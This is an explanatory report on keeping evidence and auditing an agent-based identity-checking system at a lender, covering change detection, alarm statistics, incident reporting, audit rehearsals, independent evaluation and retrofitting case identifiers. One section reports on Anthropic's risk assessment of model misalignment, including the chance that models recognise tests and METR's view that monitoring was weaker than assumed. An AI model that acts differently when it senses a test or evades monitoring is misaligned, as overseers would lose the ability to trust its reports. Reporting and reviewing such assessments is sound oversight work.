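Two other rules give lenders a reason to keep a record of changes. A lender that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the new rules unless their design changes significantly. A lender that relies on this exemption has to be able to show what it has changed.

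### Changes that the vendor does not announce

The lender can apply its change procedure only to changes it knows about. A vendor may update a hosted model without telling its customers, and the lender can't inspect the model to find out. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but advises banks to monitor whether a vendor's model remains accurate and suitable for its purpose. Its guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but the advice applies equally well to the identity check.

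Besides fixing the model version, the contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available long enough for the lender to test its replacement. The tool layer should record the version name the vendor's server returns with each answer. Neither measure reveals a change the vendor makes under the same version name.

To detect such a change, the lender can run a fixed set of old applications through the system every night and compare the results with the stored originals. The lender should supply saved responses from the credit bureau, so that only the model can cause a difference. With 500 applications, the lender would expect five or six differences on a typical night, based on the pre-release rate of 11 in 1,000. If 20 results differ one night, the vendor has probably changed something.

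The nightly run means five times as many model calls as the lender's real cases require. Running it weekly would be cheaper, but a harmful change could then affect 700 applicants before anyone noticed, instead of about 100. The test covers only the kinds of application in the set, so the lender should add new kinds as its customers change.

When the test detects a change, the lender can send all cases to reviewers or switch to an older, already tested model until the retest is complete. It should arrange this in advance, since two reviewers can't give 100 cases a day the attention they normally give 20.

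### A rule that stayed in force too long

The identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe failed because of a change the institution made itself. The institution's policy required *step-up verification* (additional identity checks) for certain applicants, but compliance staff removed this requirement for applicants with credit scores above a threshold.

An automatic feed delivered the new text to the policy store, but a person had to approve each new version before the agents could use it, and nobody had approved this one. The agents therefore kept retrieving the old policy and sending applicants for checks they no longer needed. Internal auditors eventually noticed the problem, which neither the agents nor the operational monitoring had detected.

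The mistake made the checks stricter, so it did not let impostors through. But it caused applicants unnecessary trouble, which Guda and colleagues note raised a possible concern under US rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. If compliance staff had added a check instead of removing one, the same delay would have let applicants through without the new check.

Guda and colleagues are inconsistent about the history of the approval step. They say a delay in approval caused the failure, but elsewhere they describe the approval step and the version check as the remedy that followed. In either case, requiring approval keeps bad text out of the system but leaves outdated text in use until its replacement is approved.

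Under the proposed repair, the system would select policies first by the effective dates that compliance staff had set, and only then by most recent approval. If a newer version was awaiting approval, the system would treat the current one as about to be replaced and send the affected cases to a person instead of applying the old rule. This keeps the approval step and prevents the delay from affecting applicants without anyone noticing.

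The repair gives reviewers more work. Suppose the change affects 30 percent of applicants and takes three days to approve. On each of those days, 24 of the 80 cases that the system would normally settle alone go to a person, so the reviewers' daily total rises from 20 to 44. Two reviewers who had 42 minutes for each case now have 19. Some applicants could wait up to a week for a reviewer, which may be a greater inconvenience than the unnecessary check. Guda and colleagues propose the repair but don't report a test of it or estimate how much work it would add.

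The lender can avoid most of these repairs by approving the text before it takes effect. If compliance staff set the effective date a week ahead, the reviewer has a week to approve the new version, and the system switches to it on the right day. Repairs are then needed only for urgent changes and missed deadlines. Early approval would not help if the feed failed to deliver the new text, so someone should also regularly compare the policy store with the compliance team's own list.

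The share of applicants sent for extra checks stayed the same when it should have fallen, so an alarm for unusual activity would not have caught this failure. Whoever changes a policy should therefore write down what they expect to happen to the figures, and check a few days later whether it did.

### Setting an alarm

For other faults, a change in the figures can be the first sign of trouble. Suppose 20 percent of the lender's 100 daily cases normally go to human review. This share varies daily by chance, so the lender wants an alarm only when the variation is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

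The usual measure of chance variation is the *standard deviation*. For a share p of n independent cases, it is

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A common choice is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the normal level, so here it sounds at 32 percent. For a week's 700 cases, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points and the alarm sounds at about 24.5 percent.

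Suppose the true share rises to 26 percent. An average day then has 26 referrals, well below the 32 that would trigger the daily alarm, but an average week has 182, more than the 172 needed to trigger the weekly one.

| Period | Cases | Alarm sounds at | Chance of an alarm if the true share is 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 | 32% | about 1 in 10 |
| One week | 700 | 24.5% | about 8 in 10 |
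| 30 days | 3,000 | 22.2% | almost certain |

The lender also needs the daily alarm so that staff don't have to wait a week to find out that the passport reader has broken and 60 percent of cases are going to review. Both alarms should have lower limits too, triggering when referrals fall below 8 percent for a day or about 15.5 percent for a week. A fall in referrals could mean that a check has stopped working and doubtful cases are passing without review, even though it may look like an improvement.

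### False alarms

Even if nothing has changed, the daily alarm at 32 percent will sound about once a year by chance. That is tolerable for one measure, but a lender that tracks 50 such measures, for example by document type, state and agent, should expect about one false alarm a week. If it lowers the limit to two standard deviations, or 28 percent, it should expect nearly two a day, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

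The formula also assumes that cases are independent and that every day is alike. Applications may follow a weekly pattern or arrive in a rush after an advertisement, which makes the figures vary more than the formula predicts. The lender should check its limits against several months of its own data by counting how often each alarm would have sounded.

An organization can keep strict alarms for a few measures that would indicate serious harm, and review the rest weekly. Each alarm needs a named person to investigate it, a deadline and a record of what they found. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring to compliance evidence and to the people responsible.

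A real increase in referrals may not be caused by a fault in the model. The lender sends applicants with residence permits to human reviewers, so if their share of applications rises by six percentage points, referrals could rise from 20 to about 26 percent while the system works as intended. Splitting the figures by document type would show this at once. The lender would still need to respond, because it would be serving different people from those it planned for and might need more reviewers.

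### Outcomes that arrive late

The share of cases sent to review is available the same day, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were right. The Federal Reserve advises banks to compare a model's outputs with what actually happened. For an identity check, this can take months, because an impostor may make the first few payments before disappearing. A genuine applicant who was refused may never complain.

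Suppose the system wrongly rejects 15 of 3,000 applicants a month, and the lender wants to notice if this doubles. If the lender knew about every mistake, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound at 27 mistakes a month, and would catch a rise to 30 about 75 percent of the time. If only one in five wrongly rejected applicants complains, the lender normally hears of three mistakes a month, and the alarm sounds at nine. When the number of mistakes doubles, the lender hears of about six, and the alarm sounds only 15 percent of the time.

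The lender can find more of these mistakes by rechecking only the automatic rejections. If 300 of the 3,000 cases end in an automatic rejection, a second reviewer who rechecks those 300 could find all 15 wrongful ones. A random sample of 300 from all the cases would contain only one or two. Rechecking every rejection is expensive, so the lender might do it for a month after each major change and recheck a sample at other times.

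The lender can also track earlier signs, such as how often reviewers overturn a proposal, how many fields the extraction program leaves empty, and how many applicants give up before they get a decision. It can use these to decide where to look while it waits for the outcomes, though they don't prove that the system is making more mistakes.

### Responding to an incident

When an alarm, complaint or audit indicates that the system may have harmed people, the lender has to limit the harm without destroying evidence of what caused it.

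1. **Stop or restrict the system.** If the fault affects one document type, staff can send only those cases to reviewers. If they don't know how far it extends, they should stop all automatic decisions.
2. **Preserve the records.** Staff save the exact model settings, prompts, policy and logs, and suspend any scheduled deletion. They do this before anyone repairs or restarts the system.
3. **Find the affected cases.** Staff search the evidence records for the faulty version. They also look for people whom the search would miss, such as applicants who gave up partway.
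4. **Correct the decisions.** Reviewers reopen the cases, and the lender tells the applicants and sends new letters where the original reasons were wrong.
5. **Report the incident** to the authorities that are entitled to know, and later tell them what the investigation found.

In an example with invented figures, the stale policy applied for 12 days after it should have ended, and the system handled 1,200 cases in that time. A search for the old version finds all 1,200, but only the 360 applicants with high credit scores should have been treated differently. Of these, 330 passed the extra check and were only delayed. The other 30 failed it or gave up, and reviewers should reopen their cases first.

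Rolling back to an earlier version is a common remedy, and the FDA suggests that manufacturers decide in advance when to do so. It would not have worked here, because the earlier version was the problem. An old model may also no longer work with the current policy and tools, so the lender should test a rollback before it needs one.

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. It has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

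| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Two weeks of unnecessary identity checks would probably not count as a serious incident, but a system that rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin could well be one, because it would breach their fundamental rights. Like post-market monitoring, the reporting duty will matter in practice once the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template that providers can use to prepare.

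A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who edits the prompt to see whether the fault disappears could break this rule. If the lender has saved a complete copy of the system, the engineer can experiment on that instead.

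### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, gave the authorities a video of a serious crash but still faced a criminal charge over its report. The following account comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle failed to detect that she was underneath it, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

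The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in a video call, but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical problems prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although it had to include "post-crash details". Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but another report, ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*, the first report to mention it came a month after the crash.

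Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that employees preferred to let the "video speak for itself" in meetings with regulators (Fortune, 2024). They intended to play the whole video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had misunderstood what regulators need to know and when.

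Investigators and prosecutors differed on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish such intent. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine on top of a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. California had already suspended its licence to operate driverless cars.

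Cruise's records were good enough to establish what had happened, but its written and spoken accounts were inadequate, and handing over the video did not make up for that. A lender could make the same mistake by giving an examiner 1,200 case files without mentioning that the system had applied the wrong policy to them.

Someone who did not write the incident report should compare it with a timeline drawn from the records. The report should describe in plain words every event that caused or worsened the harm, even if the attached files already show it. If staff later discover that a report was incomplete, they should correct it explicitly and tell everyone who received it.

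## Testing whether the evidence holds up under audit

A lender can keep every record it planned to keep and still not know whether an outsider could use them. It is better to discover any problems in a rehearsal than during a bank examination.

### A rehearsal with 59 cases

Someone outside the team that runs the identity check can organise the rehearsal in six steps:

1. Write down what counts as rebuilding a decision. For example, the reviewer must find the inputs, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the tool calls, any human action, the outcome and the factors, all within two hours.
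2. Draw 59 decisions at random from the past quarter. The list should come from the letter service and the system that opens accounts, because a decision with no evidence record would be missing from any list taken from the audit store.
3. Give the reviewer the case identifiers and nothing else. The reviewer may not ask the engineers for help or rely on the agent's own account.
4. Have the reviewer rebuild each decision and write down the reasons for it before opening the letter.
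5. Compare those reasons with the ones the applicant received.
6. Find the cause of each failure, and search the other records for the same fault.

The team should not learn which cases are in the sample until the reviewer has finished, or it may tidy up the files.

If only 95 percent of all cases could be rebuilt, the chance of rebuilding all 59 in a random sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Rebuilding all 59 therefore supports, at 95 percent confidence, the claim that at least 95 percent of all cases can be rebuilt. The 3/n rule uses the same reasoning.

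A larger sample that tolerates one failure gives the same confidence, and a good system is less likely to fail it:

| Share of all cases that can be rebuilt | Chance of 59 successes out of 59 | Chance of at most 1 failure in 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 98% | 30% | 44% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 94% | over 99% |

The lender has to choose between the two plans before it starts. Suppose it draws 59 cases, finds one failure, and only then draws another 34, hoping to reach 93 with a single failure. A system at the 95 percent mark then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.5 percent.

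When comparing reasons, the reviewer should check the dates as carefully as the wording. If the system recorded a factor after it sent the letter, somebody may have supplied that reason afterwards. Vague letters are harder to judge. In case 4711, a letter saying only "we could not verify your identity" would be true, but it would not tell the applicant that the surnames differed and that a marriage certificate might settle the matter. The lender should count vague letters separately from false ones, because fixing them requires better wording rather than better records.

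### What the sample cannot reveal

At 100 cases a day, 5 percent of a year's decisions is 1,825 cases. Even with a perfect result in the rehearsal, there could still be that many applicants whose approval or refusal nobody could explain.

The sample is also poor at finding faults concentrated in one place. If the audit store failed for one day, 59 cases drawn from the whole year would miss that day about 85 percent of the time. If one applicant in 50 uses a residence permit, the sample has a 30 percent chance of including no such applicants. If one case in ten ends in an automatic rejection, only about six of the 59 will be rejections, which are the decisions the lender is most likely to have to defend. To make the 95 percent claim about rejections, the lender has to draw a sample of 59 rejections.

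Applicants who gave up at intake never got a decision, so they are not on the list. The rehearsal also does not test whether the decisions were right.

### Looking for actions that left no record

Financial auditors pick entries in the books and look for the goods, and they also pick goods in the warehouse and look for the entries. The 59 cases mostly test the first direction, from the lender's records to what happened. To test the second, the reviewer starts with effects in the outside world and looks for the record behind each one.

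Such sources include the credit bureau's bills, the printing firm's list of letters posted, the accounts the bank actually opened, and the complaints department's files. The reviewer might take 59 opened accounts and ask for the approval behind each. An account with no approval on record is a more serious finding than an incomplete case file, because it means something can open an account without passing the control point.

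The reviewer can also check what the agents' accounts are permitted to do. Access reviews in Guda and colleagues' deployment showed that accounts can have permissions that no role justifies. For each account that can reach the credit bureau or the letter service, the reviewer should ask which task needs that access. If nobody can name one, the reviewer can check that account for unrecorded actions.

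Finally, the lender can test its monthly comparison with the bureau's bill by planting a lookup that bypasses the tool layer. With the bureau's agreement, a tester looks up an invented applicant without telling anyone on the team. If the comparison doesn't find this lookup, it probably wouldn't find a real one that bypassed the tool layer either.

### What makes a reviewer independent

The lender's own audit staff can run this rehearsal, but an outside reviewer is more convincing if that reviewer can see and understand the evidence, is allowed to publish what it shows, and doesn't depend on the lender for money.

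AI developers have been working out these conditions publicly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise, including in how evaluations go wrong, and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

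In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing but not what it is. A lender's auditor will also have to withhold some things, such as applicants' names and details that would help fraudsters, and can use the same kind of table.

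In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that the evidence should be public wherever possible. She thinks outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard questions. She also points out that publishing the evidence and methods lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

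In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR disclosed the social ties itself, but Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants it would probably have to recuse itself. Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority is the hardest objection to answer, because neither candour nor skill gives an evaluator a right to stay. A bank examiner has a legal right to see a lender's files, which a reviewer invited by the lender lacks. The lender can narrow this difference with a contract that lets the reviewer finish the work and publish the result, whatever it is.

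There is good evidence from environmental auditing that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors working under that arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Other plants got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These randomly assigned auditors falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed the payment, the choice of auditor and the rechecking together, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. A single lender can't set up a central fund, but its board, rather than the executive who runs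 the system, could choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance, and have a second firm repeat a few of the tests.

### A framework for third-party assurance

An independent reviewer needs a method for examining an AI system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe one they designed at Carnegie Mellon University and tried out. They use "assurance" to mean a review of both how people built a system and what it produces, which can take place at any stage of the system's life.

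The reviewer first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and end users, and the communities it affects. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it afterwards. The reviewer then interviews these people using prepared questions, and collects the data, code, models and documents.

Next, the reviewer grades each topic on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, a team might think hard about how a tool would fit into the office's work (a good process) but still build one that fits badly (a poor outcome). The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a company can't earn a better grade by withholding its files.

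Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One labelled business documents for a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people, three of them end users. They also showed the framework to six experts, three with a background in financial services, two from the car industry and one from a nonprofit.

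They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, works in different organisations, and finds problems specific to a system. They also learned that reviewers need flexibility in applying it and that the timing of a review matters.

This is thin support, as Kim and colleagues largely acknowledge by calling the study exploratory. The people who applied the framework had also designed it, and they used the first system to write the grading scale before grading that system with it. They found the experts through their own contacts, and the experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. The firm had already retired its document tool, and the housing tool was still in testing, so the study provides little evidence about reviewing a system in regular use. The framework lists affected communities, such as housing applicants, as a group to consult, but none of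 the people interviewed belonged to them.

Kim and colleagues say that researchers would need to assign such reviews at random and follow the organisations for years to show that the reviews improve systems. In the meantime, a lender could use the interview questions and the separate grades for process and outcome. It would still need the 59 cases, because interviews can establish only that staff believe the records are complete.

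### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence

A reviewer's verdict can be more complicated than pass or fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that the misalignment risk rating rose from "very low" to "low".

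In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They did not think Anthropic had shown that its alignment training or safeguards were the reason. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

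The review was fairly light. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither.

A review of the identity check could easily reach the same verdict, accepting the conclusion but rejecting the evidence for it. Suppose the lender claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants get approved with a forged document, and offers tests of its forgery detector as evidence. A reviewer finds that the tests used crude forgeries and that the detector misses half of the good ones. However, only 1 applicant in 10,000 presents a forged document, so the claim would be true even if the detector did nothing. Then a criminal gang discovers the product, and 1 applicant in 100 presents a good forgery. The detector still misses half of these, so 1 applicant in 200 now gets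 approved with a forged document, and the claim is false even though the system has not changed.

The value of a test depends on how often it would give the same result if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer is already 90 percent sure, for other reasons, that a risk is low. A set of tests would come out reassuring 95 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 80 percent of the time if it were high. After a reassuring result, the reviewer's confidence should be

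0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 91 percent

The tests have raised the reviewer's confidence by one percentage point. If they gave reassuring results only 10 percent of the time when the risk was high, the same result would raise that confidence to about 99 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer who doubts that a method could detect danger gives little weight to its reassuring results.

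Anyone who accepts a claim for a reason other than the one offered should record that reason, because it determines when the claim expires. The lender's claim about forgeries depends on how many forgers apply, so the lender needs to count them and set a level at which it will stop relying on the claim. By the same reasoning, METR's agreement about misalignment lapses as the models become more capable.

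METR has previously judged a report's conclusions separately from its arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a concern that a yes-or-no verdict would have left out.

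### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office prosecutions show what can happen when defendants cannot test the evidence against them. From 1999 the Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that contained no AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

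The law made these cases hard to defend. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission advised that it served no useful purpose. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

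A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in error logs and transaction data that Fujitsu held and the Post Office controlled. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's faults and had not received what they needed.

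A civil action by 555 claimants led to the first proper examination of Horizon. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own Act.

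The 2024 Act quashed the convictions but left the presumption about computer evidence unchanged. It was still the law in England and Wales in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming it. The ministry wanted to focus on evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's records, and leave out material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages. Anyone who expects to use computer records in an English criminal court will need to check whether the law has changed since then.

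A branch shortfall reported by Horizon had to be compared with something outside the system, such as the cash in the branch, the customers' receipts or the bank's own entries. A reviewer working only from Horizon's records could have rebuilt the shortfall step by step and arrived at the same false figure. Tamper-evident storage would not have corrected such figures, and the 59-case rehearsal would not have been enough by itself.

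A lender is in the Post Office's position whenever it holds all the records about an applicant's case. To rely on those records fairly, it should be ready to give the applicant's expert the list of known faults, the system's change history, the names of those who could alter its data, and the raw records for the case. The rehearsal can include this too, with a reviewer who plays the expert and tries to prove the system wrong.

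### Signs that an audit tested only the paperwork

A reader can often tell from an audit report whether anybody looked beyond the documents. These signs should cause concern:

- The organisation chose the cases, or knew in advance which ones the auditor would open.
- The auditor confirmed that a logging policy exists but never tried to find a decision in the logs.
- The evidence consists of screenshots and summaries that staff prepared for the audit.
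- Every fault in the report is a missing signature or an outdated document, and none concerns a decision about a person.
- Nobody attempted a forbidden action to see whether the controls would stop it.
- The auditor spoke to managers but not to the reviewers who handle referred cases or to anyone the system had refused.
- All comparisons were between the organisation's own records.
- The report doesn't say what the auditor could not see, or what result would have counted as a failure.

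## Adding controls to a system already in use

Many organisations that need this evidence already have a system in daily use that has no case identifier or control point. The usual warning is that adding these later is harder than building them in from the start. That warning combines six separate difficulties, some of which are much better supported than others.

### Six difficulties

- **Lost evidence.** Nobody can create missing records afterwards, and rerunning an old application only shows what today's system would decide.
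- **Missing fields.** A tool whose only input is a passport number has nowhere to put a case identifier.
- **Hidden routes.** Guda and colleagues list direct calls to a service, software libraries that nobody connected to the records, and scripts that staff run separately. A new control point covers none of these until somebody finds them.
- **Revalidation.** Adding a control changes the system, so tests of the old version may no longer apply.
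- **Dependence on present behaviour.** Staff build their routines around a system, and other software relies on its outputs.
- **Contracts.** A lender may need its vendor's logs but have no right to them under the contract it signed. It also has less bargaining power once its business depends on that vendor.

Dependence is easy to overlook because improving one part of a process can cause a fault in another. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may then perform worse, even though it is unchanged, because its makers validated it with the old scores. Similarly, a lender that adds a stricter check could overwhelm its reviewers, whose working day was planned around 20 referrals.

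### The case-identifier retrofit

The identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe went into use without a case identifier on its tool calls. Its tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, and kept logs that were good enough for debugging. But an auditor could not reliably trace a refused application to the document retrievals and policy checks behind the refusal.

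The engineers first made the identifier a mandatory header on every tool call. They then changed every existing tool to accept the identifier and pass it on, because a tool could otherwise ignore the header. This changed each tool's interface, so they had to test and validate each one again before it could handle regulated cases. Finally, the system began to log every tool response with the identifier.

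The orchestrating agent's log, the tool log and the record of the refusal now shared one reference. An auditor could follow a case forward from its opening to the recommendation, or backward from a refusal to the policy documents the agents had retrieved. Internal auditors were able to reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case, though presumably only for cases after the change, since the new header could not add identifiers to old log entries.

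The identifier also makes searches faster. At 100 cases a day and 50 events per case, a lender records about 1.8 million events a year. An index of identifiers lets an auditor read only the 50 events that belong to a case, however large the store becomes.

Guda and colleagues conclude that teams must plan for auditability when they design a tool's interface, because better logging cannot recover a value that the tool never received. Their explanation is convincing, but they don't report how many tools they changed, how long it took or what it cost. A team that had planned for the identifier would still have had to write and test it, so retrofitting added the rework and a second round of validation. Nobody outside the institution can say how much time or money these took.

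### What timestamps can recover

When logs lack identifiers, auditors can try to match calls to cases by time. If case 4711 was the only active case at 14:02, a credit-bureau call at that time must belong to it. If another case was active too, the call could belong to either.

Suppose cases start at random, and an average of *m* other cases are active at the time of a call. The chance that no other case is active is e⁻ᵐ, under the Poisson distribution. A lender that spreads 100 cases over a ten-hour day, and takes six minutes over each, has an average of one other active case. The chance that an auditor can match a single call to its case by time alone is then e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. Rebuilding a decision that used six independent calls requires matching all six, which has a chance of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent.

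| Other active cases, on average | One call can be matched | All six calls can be matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5% | about 1 in 66 million |

The last column assumes that the six calls are independent, which would be roughly true if the system worked on each case in short bursts hours apart. If all six fall within one six-minute stretch, they tend to be identifiable or ambiguous together, because one neighbouring case can overlap with several of them. When every case lasts six minutes and makes calls from beginning to end, the chance that a given case overlaps with no other is e⁻², or about 14 percent. The auditor could then rebuild about 4,900 of a year's 36,500 cases by time alone, compared with about 90 if the calls were independent.

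The credit bureau's records name the person whose file it supplied, so the lender can match those calls to applicants with some confidence. A policy lookup looks the same for every applicant, so its contents can't be used for matching, yet it is often the call that matters most in explaining a refusal.

Auditors should label any inferred match as an inference and store it apart from the original log, so that later readers can tell it from a real record.

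### Do late fixes cost more?

Software engineers have long believed a general version of the retrofit argument, that the longer a fault stays in a system, the more effort it takes to fix. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their time in detail and recorded the phases in which each fault arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it dealt with, so the time per fault includes finding the fault, fixing it and checking the fix.

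| Where the fault arose | Median time if fixed at first review or inspection | Median time if fixed in system test |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Almost none of the differences between phases were statistically significant. The exception was for faults from the planning phase, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit tests and 8 minutes in a requirements review.

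The older figures were far higher. Barry Boehm's widely copied 1981 chart, based on work at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, showed the cost of fixing a fault rising about a hundredfold on larger projects before the software was delivered. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM later reported that a fault on a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. Menzies and colleagues could not check these ratios because the underlying data were no longer available or had never been published. They also examined nine sources that a report on NASA projects had cited as evidence of this rise in cost. Only one used data from real projects.

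Some older studies had already found small increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Royce found that costs rose only slowly during coding and testing on a million-line missile-defence system. Design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm attributed the slow rise to the team having dealt with architectural risks early, so the example also supports settling the architecture first.

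The 171 projects are weak evidence about a retrofit, for several reasons:

- The data stop at delivery, whereas a retrofit by definition comes later. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases before delivery too, so their absence still counts against the theory.
- The projects were small. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code.
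- All of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it.
- The study did not separate serious faults from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation.

The times also varied so much that the statistical test could have missed a moderate increase. In every row of the table, the median was higher in system test. Among faults in requirements, the slowest tenth took at least 126 minutes to fix in system test, compared with 42 in the first review. The data are compatible with late fixes taking somewhat longer, but they do not support a rule that every late fix takes a hundred times as long.

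### Which difficulties survive

A lender that finds a wrong threshold or a badly worded letter template in a running system has no reason to expect the fix to be very expensive. Both are ordinary faults of the kind Menzies and colleagues studied, and modern tools make them easy to correct.

The lost-evidence argument still holds even if the engineering costs the same next year, because by then the lender will have made another 36,500 decisions that it may be unable to explain.

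Adding missing fields is closer to an architectural change, because a case identifier has to pass through every tool. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about the basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse. Among these studies, only Royce's factor of two was measured, and it comes from one project.

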